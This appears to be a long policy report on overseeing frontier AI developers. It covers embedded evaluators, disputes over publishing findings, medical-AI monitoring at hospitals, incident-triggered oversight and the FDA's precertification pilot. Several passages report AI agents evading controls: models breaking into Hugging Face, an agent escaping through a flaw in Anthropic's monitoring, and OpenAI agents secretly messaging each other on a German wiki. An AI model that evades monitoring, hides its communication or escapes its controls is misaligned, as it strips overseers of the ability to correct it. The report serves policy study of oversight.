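OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will study OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat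 Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail, and they fall well short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
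| Access | Similar to that of employees who do comparable work | Privileged, but not "employee-like" by Transluce's own description |
| Requests for more access | Granted unless the developer gives a specific reason | OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and the outcome |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined sensitive information | OpenAI may request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information |
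| Models used only inside the company | A central subject of the assessment | Transluce may test at least one but can't publish the results |
| Last step in escalation | A government body | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious of these limits. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so the ban could keep the most important findings from the public. The board committee will receive the complete version.

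In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

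### The dispute over publishing findings

Before the September promises, developers controlled some evaluators' reports. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results. Amodei later said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

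The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

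Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic responded that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

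The fear of leaks is reasonable, and some redaction is in the public interest. A report on the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, for instance, could omit the name of the setting that let an agent escape and still make clear that escape was possible. But another person told Reuters that the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A right to approve the whole report is much more dangerous than a right to remove details, because it lets the company delay or suppress a finding without saying which secret it is protecting.

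One practical safeguard is for evaluators to tell readers whether companies have redacted anything important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise. Apollo Research can make similar statements about its pilot at OpenAI. However, according to a condition quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

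### Whether a developer can back out

A company that admits auditors voluntarily can also end their access. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei proposed his rules while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public.

OpenAI's programme already gives critics some evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes it because it is voluntary, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The pilots could still expand to the access Altman described.

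A company could also narrow an audit without changing the contract, by making its staff afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says the three broke its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns, which the researchers dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that fear and unclear rules will weaken outside scrutiny.

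Supporters of private auditing can answer that companies will find it harder to back out of an audit when its terms are public. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, so customers, investors and legislators can see if access shrinks. Buyers can add pressure, for instance if governments refuse to purchase unaudited systems. These incentives are real, but they are weakest when a company has discovered something so damaging that its disclosure would hurt the company more than bad publicity about ending the audit.

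Purely voluntary audits also put the companies that volunteer at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues worry that participants take on legal and reputational risks that developers avoid by refusing evaluators, which could discourage everyone from taking part. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage, at least among developers under the same law. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* paired voluntary steps with proposals for legislation.

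So the objection applies more to a voluntary scheme than to private auditing itself. A law could require every frontier developer to have an auditor and forbid it to dismiss one without a regulator's consent. It could also let auditors report refused requests directly to officials, and set the grounds for redaction, which companies now negotiate in each contract. The regulator would need the power to punish obstruction and enough technical staff to judge whether a developer had a good reason to refuse a request.

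Until Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, embedded assessments in the US will probably depend on the developers' consent, unless Congress acts sooner.

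## The case for sharing oversight with the places that use AI

Public supervisors and private auditors would do most of their work at the developer. Neither could watch a model in every hospital, school or office that uses it, and a model that performs well in one place can perform badly in another. Supporters of distributed oversight therefore want these institutions to do part of the checking. Most writing on this idea concerns medicine, where errors can injure patients and where hospitals already keep records that can reveal those errors.

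### Why central review misses so much

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022) that many medical AI tools never reach the FDA. Hospitals and insurers build tools for their own use, and the agency doesn't usually review them. When Price wrote, it had apparently not reviewed any of the AI tools made by vendors of electronic health records either. Those tools are common. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% had models from their records vendor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*

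The FDA could review every tool and still not know where each one works. A program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs from one specified camera should do about as well in Alabama as in Boston, but a program that forecasts patient numbers may work only at the hospital that built it. It is often hard to tell in advance which tools will work well in new places. For example, the results of detecting skin cancer from photographs depend heavily on patients' skin colour, even though the task seems the same everywhere.

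Performance also changes over time, even if the software stays the same. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes how models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became much less accurate in 2020, when the pandemic changed which patients were in hospital. Working conditions matter too, because an alert that helps a well-staffed ward may only distract a busy one. Most problems reported to the FDA about AI devices were technical, but problems with how people used a device were four times as likely to involve harm.

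Panch, Duralde and colleagues (2022), in *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*, add that central regulators will have too much to review. They projected that the FDA would receive 185 AI devices in 2025 and 274 in 2030, almost three times its workload when they wrote, and they considered this an underestimate. If each of those 274 devices went to 100 hospitals, an agency would need 27,400 checks to cover one year's products at every site, and it would have to repeat many of them as the models and patients changed.

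### A worked example: one model at two hospitals

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia in X-rays well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.

Suppose a developer tests a similar model at large teaching hospitals, where 20% of the patients scanned have pneumonia. The model flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. A regulator confirms these results and approves the model. A rural hospital then buys it. Only 5% of the patients scanned there have pneumonia, and the hospital's older X-ray machine produces blurrier images. On those images, the model flags only 70% of patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 20% of those without it.

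| Per 1,000 patients scanned | Pneumonia cases | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospitals | 200 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 69% |
| Rural patients, modern machine | 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| Rural patients, older machine | 50 | 35 | 15 | 190 | 16% |

The change in patients alone cuts the share of correct alerts by more than half, although the model reads each image as well as before. With the older machine, the model misses three times as many cases, and about five in six alerts are false, so staff may start to ignore them.

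An audit of the developer might find nothing wrong, because the test records would be honest and the software unchanged. A careful auditor might ask whether the developer had tested the software with older machines, and could insist on a warning to buyers. But the auditor wouldn't know which machine this hospital owned, how many of its patients had pneumonia, or whether its nurses had stopped reading the alerts.

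The hospital could find out by running the model silently, so that its answers didn't affect anyone's treatment, and comparing them with the final diagnoses. The University of Michigan does this for at least six months before it decides whether to use a model. Duke University's hospitals first set targets relative to ordinary care. They then test the model on old records and on current ones, run it in the background for a small group of testers, and finally study it on new patients. Price stresses that monitoring has to continue after the launch.

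The more patients the rural hospital scans, the sooner it would notice the fault. With 200 scans a month, it would see 60 pneumonia cases in six months. The model would catch about 42 of them, compared with the 54 expected from the developer's figures, and that gap is too large to plausibly be chance. A hospital with 20 scans a month would see only six cases over the same period, of which the model might catch four. A model that truly catches 90% of cases would catch four or fewer out of six about 11% of the time, so the hospital couldn't be confident that anything was wrong.

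The smaller hospital would notice the false alarms sooner, since it would get about 23 in six months instead of 11. But the missed cases are more dangerous, and someone has to check patients the model cleared to find them.

### Dividing the work between hospitals and regulators

Panch and colleagues propose a hybrid in which local regulation is the default. Central regulators would review only the highest-stakes tools, such as those that act without a clinician's review, could do serious harm, or are designed to serve a whole country. They view medical AI as clinical knowledge written into software. Governments don't approve each of a doctor's methods the way they approve drugs, and Panch and colleagues see no reason to treat the same knowledge differently once it is in an algorithm.

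Each hospital would need specialists in clinical AI and a separate body to oversee them, much as ethics boards oversee medical research. The plan also requires clear rules on liability, shared data for testing, public involvement, and registers of which patients AI has affected. Hospitals usually know who received a particular drug, but often can't tell who has had a "dose of AI". Panch and colleagues accept that their plan is not yet feasible, and that it moves the burden of regulation to hospitals without reducing it.

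Price has also developed a collaborative version with Mark Sendak, who works on health AI at Duke, and other colleagues. In this version central regulators support the hospitals' checks, and Price wants performance data shared among hospitals, regulators, academics and professional organisations.

Hospitals need more information from developers than they get. A study of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 found that fewer than a third came with separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter with results by age. A federal rule requires vendors to disclose how they trained and tested the AI in electronic health records, but the Trump administration proposed weakening that rule in December 2025.

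Regulators also learn too little from hospitals. Between 2010 and 2023, five products accounted for 98% of the reports of harm or malfunction that the FDA received about AI devices, and most described the error only as a "malfunction". When software misses a pneumonia, the error can look like an ordinary misdiagnosis, so nobody may think to report the software. In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

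The collaborative version seems stronger than leaving most regulation to hospitals. The rural hospital could discover that the model works badly with its X-ray machine, but it has no good way to warn every other hospital that owns the same machine. A regulator could warn them and make the developer fix the model or restrict its sale.

### Hospitals without the staff or data

The main objection is that many hospitals can't do this work. Price himself calls relying on each site to build its own system "a recipe for failure". His examples of good local oversight all come from wealthy academic hospitals. Even at Michigan, committee members usually review models on top of their other duties, and a small hospital may have nobody with the right skills.

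The work is also expensive. Price cites a 2017 estimate of $90,000 to validate one kidney model and fit it into a hospital's routine, compared with more than $215,000 to develop it. A hospital with ten such models would pay $900,000 before any continued monitoring, and insurers rarely cover that either.

Surveys suggest that many hospitals check their predictive models, but unevenly. About 65% of 2,425 US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used such models, the University of Minnesota reports. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to evaluate their models. The study's lead author, Paige Nong, warned of a "growing digital divide" that could threaten patient safety, according to Healthcare Dive.

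The next year's figures look better. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% checked it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after it had gone into use, according to Becker's Hospital Review. However, fewer hospitals did these checks for all or most of their models. A hospital that tested only one of its twenty models could still be counted as testing, and the surveys didn't measure how good the tests were.

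Small and rural hospitals have been slower to adopt predictive AI, which limits the danger for now but also means they miss the benefits. Price thinks places short of specialists may have the most to gain.

Where a hospital can't test its tools, the job falls to individual doctors. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) considers them poorly prepared for it. They often fail to notice flawed models, even when software explains the model's answers, and they tend to trust automated advice. In the pneumonia example, a doctor would probably notice the false alarms but would have less reason to recheck a patient the model had cleared.

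In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, jointly published guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to put somebody with technical expertise in charge, ask vendors how they tested their tools, test the tools locally, and pay closest attention to monitoring those that affect treatment. It also recommends that hospitals report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation that can warn others. But reporting is voluntary, and hospitals that don't monitor their tools will find few problems to report.

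To keep the work manageable, the guidance lets hospitals use their existing safety committees and rely on vendors for some of the monitoring. This helps a hospital with few staff, but a dashboard supplied by the vendor is a weak check on the vendor's own product.

The Joint Commission followed with a voluntary certification in June 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) notes that the certification assesses a hospital's governance, safeguards and training, not individual AI products. A certified hospital could therefore still be using a poor model, though it should have a better chance of noticing.

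### Sharing the cost of local checks

Supporters of distributed oversight reply that hospitals don't have to do all of this alone. The Coalition for Health AI and the FDA have proposed national assurance laboratories, run by academic medical centres or similar bodies. Developers could have these laboratories test their models for performance and bias, according to *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $90,000 on the same model, they would spend $90 million in total. A laboratory could do some of that work once, although each hospital would still have to fit the model into its own routine and check it on its own patients.

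Small hospitals could also pool their results. Ten hospitals with 20 scans a month each would together see 60 pneumonia cases in six months, as many as the larger hospital in the example. But they would have to record what equipment each hospital uses. If nine had modern machines, on which the model catches 90% of cases, and one had the older machine, the overall rate would be 88%, high enough to hide the risk to patients at the hospital with the older machine.

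A legal duty to monitor may achieve little without such help. The EU AI Act expects organisations that use high-risk medical AI to oversee it, but *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) points out that these organisations still need clearer guidance on overseeing systems that keep learning. More generally, checks after installation remain inconsistent, and hospitals often have to invent their own. The paper proposes shared registries that vendors, hospitals, patient groups and independent auditors would use to monitor performance together.

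Central bodies could provide money and advice too. Price suggests that the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, could pay hospitals for using AI on condition that they share data on how well it works. He also wants experts to identify which checks matter most when a hospital can't afford them all, and which are so essential that a hospital unable to do them shouldn't use the model.

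### What users cannot inspect

Even a well-funded hospital can compare a model's answers with what happened to its patients, but it can't examine how the developer trained the model, who can copy the weights, or what AI agents do inside the company. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to reserve the right to audit how vendors handle patient data. That right doesn't cover the rest of the vendor's business, and a small hospital has little bargaining power to ask for more.

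This limit matters most for frontier developers. The flaw that METR's employee found in Anthropic's monitoring affected agents working inside the company, so no customer could have noticed it. Local monitoring also works best for errors that happen often. A hospital has pneumonia cases every month, but its records would show no sign of somebody elsewhere using the same general-purpose model to help make a chemical weapon.

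Users could still help an auditor decide where to look. If forty hospitals reported worse results in the same week, the developer might well have changed the model. The auditor could then ask what had changed, who approved it, and why the developer's tests had missed the problem, none of which the hospitals could learn from their own records.

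## The case for limited oversight triggered by events

Supporters of limited oversight want officials to investigate AI developers only when an event gives them a reason, such as forty hospitals reporting worse results. Companies would publish how they manage risk and report serious incidents, and the law would protect employees who expose lies.

Some people who worry about catastrophe still favor limited oversight. They argue that nobody yet knows in much detail what a safe developer does, so a permanent inspectorate created now could spend years enforcing the wrong checks. Disclosure is cheaper and easier to reverse, and it would give legislators evidence for designing better oversight.

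### Disclosure first, investigation later

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) sets out the disclosure part. Each of the largest developers would publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks, such as a model helping to make biological weapons, and would certify that it follows the framework. When it released a model, it would also publish a system card summarising the tests, their results and the safeguards. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal.

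That ban matters mainly because it helps whistleblowers. Suppose a framework promises a biological weapons test before every release, and an engineer learns that managers skipped the test but certified compliance anyway. Because of the ban, she can report a breach of the law, and existing whistleblower protections apply to her. Otherwise, she might only be able to complain that her colleagues took a risk she disagreed with.

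Officials would learn from incident reports about failures that a framework didn't anticipate. In a 2023 policy brief, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warned that a single AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict existing agencies. The institute favoured adverse-event reporting, but also wanted third-party audits. The Future Society, a non-profit, has since called for a national incident database like those for aviation and medical devices. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) explains that companies could look for a common cause when several incidents were similar.

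Some supporters would go further and concentrate on harms that have already happened. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) praises a proposed federal framework for focusing on harms "rather than speculative risks" and raises concerns about compliance burdens that accumulate as rules multiply.

### What auditors would audit against

In June 2026, two technology trade associations opposed to standing audits asked the governor of Illinois to veto the state's audit law. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) calls mandatory audits "premature" and says the state should first find out whether qualified auditors exist and what standards they would apply. NetChoice (2026) points out that the law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which nobody has written for frontier AI safety, and that companies could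 face penalties of up to $3 million.

Trade associations have an obvious interest in this argument, but others agree with part of it. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same gap in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, where third-party audits would rely on methods that don't yet exist.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that an Illinois auditor only has to check whether a developer followed its own published framework, and that everyone has until 2028 to prepare. This is a good answer, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test using dates and records, without an agreed theory of catastrophic risk. The lack of standards is a much better reason to stop auditors from certifying that a model is safe than to stop them from checking compliance.

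The Center also concedes that some frameworks are too vague to audit, such as those that say only that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice. Vagueness is just as damaging to limited oversight, because an engineer can't expose a company for lying about a commitment it never made.

### Rules, principles and predictability

Critics of standing supervision also object that companies can't predict what officials with wide discretion will demand. This is partly a dispute about how specific the law should be. It can set rules that specify what a developer must do, such as running a named test before release, or principles that state a goal, such as keeping risks acceptable, and leave the method to the developer. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave companies less certain whether they comply.

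In 2024, *From Principles to Rules* proposed broad duties, or principles, and expected rules to replace them as good practice became clearer. American nuclear regulation had moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules towards principles. The recommendation depended on several assumptions, including that safety practices were immature and that frontier developers, with millions of customers and valuations in the billions, could cope with legal uncertainty.

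The assumption about uncertainty looks weaker after the US government restricted the release of two companies' models in June 2026. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that not even the administration knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. A rich company can survive the delay, but it may invest less in its next model. Ball's complaint applies most strongly to officials who have published no criteria, but a supervisor that had to give written reasons would be easier to predict.

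Supporters of limited oversight can't simply adopt the 2024 recommendation, because it paired principles with close oversight. Someone has to judge whether a developer has met a broad duty, and *From Principles to Rules* suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Without such oversight, companies would be "checking their own homework", as Brundage and colleagues put it.

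The 2024 analysis does help them on one point. It found that the law could already specify which categories of information developers must report, so disclosure is one of the few duties that legislators could write precisely now.

### Costs, stolen files and abuse of power

NetChoice argues that compliance costs hurt small companies more than large incumbents. If an audit cost $10 million regardless of company size, it would take 10% of a $100 million research budget but only 0.1% of a $10 billion one. A sceptic might also see self-interest in Anthropic and OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law, since the leading companies can afford audits more easily than their challengers.

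A spending threshold addresses most of this objection. If the law covered only companies that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, the same audit would cost each of them less than 1% of that spending. Companies just below the threshold would still have a reason to stay below it.

Theft, which Wills counts among the drawbacks of supervision, is a more serious worry. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice's Patrick Hedger, who worries about trade secrets and private records. Theft could also harm the public, because a foreign government might use an important stolen training method to build dangerous models. Officials who investigated only after incidents would collect fewer files, but some would still be sensitive. For example, an account of how an AI agent escaped its controls could help an attacker until the developer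 fixed the fault.

The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that government chokepoints tend to expand and invite political capture. A 2026 dispute shows why companies might agree. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department then excluded it as a "supply chain risk". One federal judge concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. An appeals court upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

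However, the department did this with purchasing powers and without an AI supervisor. Refusing to create a supervisor would leave such powers in place. A statute that listed the grounds for intervention might give officials less room for abuse than powers written for another purpose.

### How much oversight Ball and Ramakrishnan accept

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is mainly about whom to regulate, and it doesn't necessarily call for limited oversight, although they want to spare small companies and worry about burdensome rules on how people use AI. The law would apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, with $1 billion a year as their example. It could then cover all of a company's risky activities, including how it guards secrets and vets employees.

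They leave open how closely officials should watch such a company. They call meaningful transparency requirements "prudent and warranted", and list other measures a law might require without endorsing any: a chief risk officer who reports to the board, independent auditors for a company's riskiest decisions, or the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

Even the least demanding version of this oversight would continue indefinitely. Developers would report at regular intervals whether they had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models, and how they had looked for them. Between reports, they would disclose major decisions likely to increase capability or risk substantially. A duty triggered by each new model would be harder to apply, because developers constantly adjust and combine models, so the law would have to define which ones were new. Ball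 and Ramakrishnan also compare developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

Dean Ball has since gone further. Shortly before he joined OpenAI, he argued in Hyperdimensional that a static framework "is not enough", because outsiders can't tell whether a company follows it or how the company uses its models to build better ones. He wants private bodies, perhaps licensed by the government, to audit developers against their own frameworks, possibly continuously and with help from AI.

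Anthropic has also changed its position. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asks for independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous deployments, with safeguards against misuse of that power. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that OpenAI also wants mandatory national safety requirements. Large developers may have commercial reasons to welcome regulation, so their change of mind proves little by itself, but it does mean that disclosure alone has lost one of its most prominent supporters.

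### Whether anyone notices the trigger

Limited oversight works only if somebody notices an incident, recognises that the law covers it, and reports it. Small failures at each step compound quickly. If, for illustration, a developer notices 80% of its serious incidents, recognises 70% of those as reportable, and reports 90% of the ones it recognises, the regulator hears about roughly half (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9).

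The chance of noticing depends on whether the problem shows outside the company.

| Problem | Who would probably notice first | What would bring it to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives many people dangerous medical advice | Users, doctors or journalists | Complaints and news reports |
| An AI agent breaks into another company | The victim, if its security is good | The victim's report, if it can identify the developer |
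| Agents evade monitoring but do no damage | The developer, if another safeguard catches them | A duty to report near misses |
| An employee copies the model weights | The developer's security team | A duty to report thefts before harm follows |
| Managers quietly drop a safety check | The staff involved | A whistleblower |

Even a public problem can go unnoticed. In 2026, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another on a dormant German wiki for two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers found this activity after monitoring had missed it, and that OpenAI's leaders then knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. OpenAI acknowledged not disclosing the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents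 took over a wiki* (2026).

Legal definitions can also exclude incidents a regulator would want to know about. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover what happened on the wiki. The legal research institute LawAI criticises California's law for making a theft of weights reportable only if it causes death or injury. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds similar uncertainty in Europe, where OpenAI reported one break-in by its models but apparently not another.

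Problems known only inside the company are the hardest for this approach to handle. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that secretly abolishes an internal safeguard against theft or sabotage. Nobody outside the company would see this happen. Employees might, but the recent dismissals at OpenAI could make them afraid to speak, and a ban on false statements protects them only if the company has lied about something specific.

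Triggers can even discourage a company from looking for problems. If strict duties begin when a developer discovers a dangerous capability, it can avoid those duties by not testing for that capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives "perverse". These incentives are one reason to base coverage on a company's spending.

### How defenders could repair the triggers

Defenders of limited oversight can accept most of these criticisms and still reject standing audits. In a policy discussion recounted by LawAI, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold said voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate. LawAI's proposals for California would require developers to report certain events whether or not anyone was hurt, including an autonomous cyberattack, a theft of unreleased weights, and a model getting around its developer's controls.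 Because these events are observable, a company would have less room to argue that an incident wasn't serious enough to report.

LawAI would also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't benefit from failing to look. Developers would report near misses and send the state a risk report every quarter, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially. After an incident, officials could demand records and testimony and work with outside experts to examine the systems involved. Developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years.

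For the EU, LawAI suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by shielding them from sanctions as aviation regulators do. This could help with minor faults, where companies stay silent mainly because they fear a fine. It would help less when a company feared losing customers or a planned share sale.

Spot checks could find some incidents that companies missed or concealed. Suppose an inspector reads the logs from one randomly chosen week in each 13-week quarter. If AI agents misbehave for nine of those weeks, the inspector has a 9 in 13 chance, or 69%, of picking a week with evidence. If the misbehaviour lasts a single day, the chance falls to 1 in 13, or about 8%. The company must also have recorded the evidence, and the inspector has to recognise it.

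With these additions, limited oversight starts to resemble continuous oversight. Quarterly reports are due whether or not anything has gone wrong, and a duty to detect incidents means little unless somebody tests the detection system. The government would also need to have technical investigators ready before an incident.

The main remaining difference is that officials couldn't search a company for faults without a trigger. The METR employee found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring through that kind of search. A spot check of the monitoring records would probably have missed the gap, because the agent's activity would not have appeared in them.

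## Can a company's practices be assessed repeatedly? The FDA's test from 2017 to 2022

Public supervisors and private auditors would both have to judge how a company works and keep that judgement up to date. The FDA tested whether officials can do this with makers of medical software in its Software Precertification pilot, which ran from July 2017 to September 2022. The agency planned to appraise a company's practices, shorten the review of its products if those practices were good, and then use regular data to check that the practices stayed good.

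The agency wanted a new method because developers modify medical device software every few weeks or months, while hardware makers modify their devices every few months or years. Brendan O'Leary, then acting head of the FDA's digital health centre, said the aim was to replace "an episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous", according to *MedCon*, a conference report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

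### The cycle the FDA had in mind

The FDA described the plan most fully in *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a working model that it revised in response to public comments. In the first step, an organisational appraisal, officials would judge a company's development processes as a whole. They would spend two to five days with the company, talk to its clinical and technical staff, and trace how its processes had shaped a sample of its products. They would look for excellence in product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", meaning that the company sought out problems and learned from them without waiting to be told.

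The company would choose which business units to put forward and which of its own performance indicators best demonstrated its quality. The FDA wrote that the appraisal was "not intended to serve as an audit".

A company that did well in the appraisal would reach one of two levels. Level 1 would be for companies with sound processes but a short track record, and would let them sell certain lower-risk software without review. Level 2 would require a proven record and would also cover some moderate-risk software. Riskier products would still need a review before sale, but a shorter one. Reviewers would examine the clinical evidence, hazards and security threats specific to the product, and skip the documents that mainly show how a company develops software, because the appraisal would already have covered that. Minor changes would need no review, even for the riskiest products.

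After that, the company would send the FDA summaries of its indicators, perhaps every quarter, and explain any unusual results. It would also monitor each product in use. The FDA gave the example of software that looks for disease in medical images. The company would record how often the software reported disease but the radiologist disagreed. If that rate rose, the company would find and correct the defect, and a later report showing that the rate had fallen again would help it keep its precertified status.

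In this example the company chooses the measure, finds the fault and reports the repair. The FDA planned to receive mostly trends and summaries instead of raw data, so it would have had little chance of noticing a fault that the company missed or did not report.

Certain events could trigger a new appraisal, including a merger, a major restructuring, a move into a new clinical field or a recurring safety problem. A company with a good record could go longer between appraisals. Eventually, accredited third parties would do the appraisals, and the FDA would monitor the quality of their work.

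### How the agency tested it

Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA chose nine companies for its test, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson. More companies volunteered as test cases from 2019, but FDA Law Blog's *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* notes that the agency didn't make clear how many took part or what kind of companies they were.

Officials began with site visits of three to four days. They later tried having companies send most of their evidence in advance and answer questions remotely. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) attributes this change partly to Covid-19 restrictions.

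The agency also compared the new method with ordinary review in two ways, set out in a test plan also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019). In the retrospective tests, staff extracted only the product-specific parts of applications that the FDA had already decided. Reviewers read these parts and listed what else they would need to know. Staff then checked whether an appraisal of the company would have supplied that information.

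In the prospective tests, a company went through an appraisal and also filed an ordinary application for a new product. Staff assembled a mock short application from the two, and an independent team tried to judge the product from it. When the team couldn't do so from the short application alone, it could ask to see specific parts of the full one. Each request pointed to something the appraisal hadn't replaced. The FDA planned to treat its model as confirmed once several applications in a row required no further changes to the model.

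The FDA always based its official decision on the full application. This protected patients, but it also meant that the FDA never tested the whole cycle with real consequences, because no company sold a product based on its appraisal and then had to perform well to keep that privilege.

The comparisons were a sensible way to test whether reviewers would reach the same decision with less paperwork, but they couldn't show whether well-run companies make safer products. The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), lists the idea that they do as a premise of the work, so the FDA didn't set out to test it.

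Alongside these tests, the FDA collected about 250 indicators that software companies use to track their own performance. They came from the pilot companies, a public workshop, public comments and published research. The FDA sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing, releases, rollbacks, services, and security. Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that it hasn't broken anything else. A rollback returns users to an earlier version after a serious fault.

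### What officials learned from the indicators

The most useful positive finding is that the FDA learned more from indicators tracked over time than from written procedures alone. Suppose two companies have the same rule that staff must fix urgent defects promptly. Over a year, the average time an urgent defect stays open falls from 30 days to 10 at one company and rises from 10 to 30 at the other. An official who read only the rule would rate them equally. The difference between rules and practice mattered at Equifax, which had sound policies but unpatched software.

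Officials could also see how far a company acted on its own indicators. Some companies could show that staff followed the documented process. Others could show that they used indicators to keep products safe, and the most mature could cite specific cases where an indicator had led them to improve a process or device. An auditor could ask any AI developer for a similar example, and a company that merely collects data would struggle to give one.

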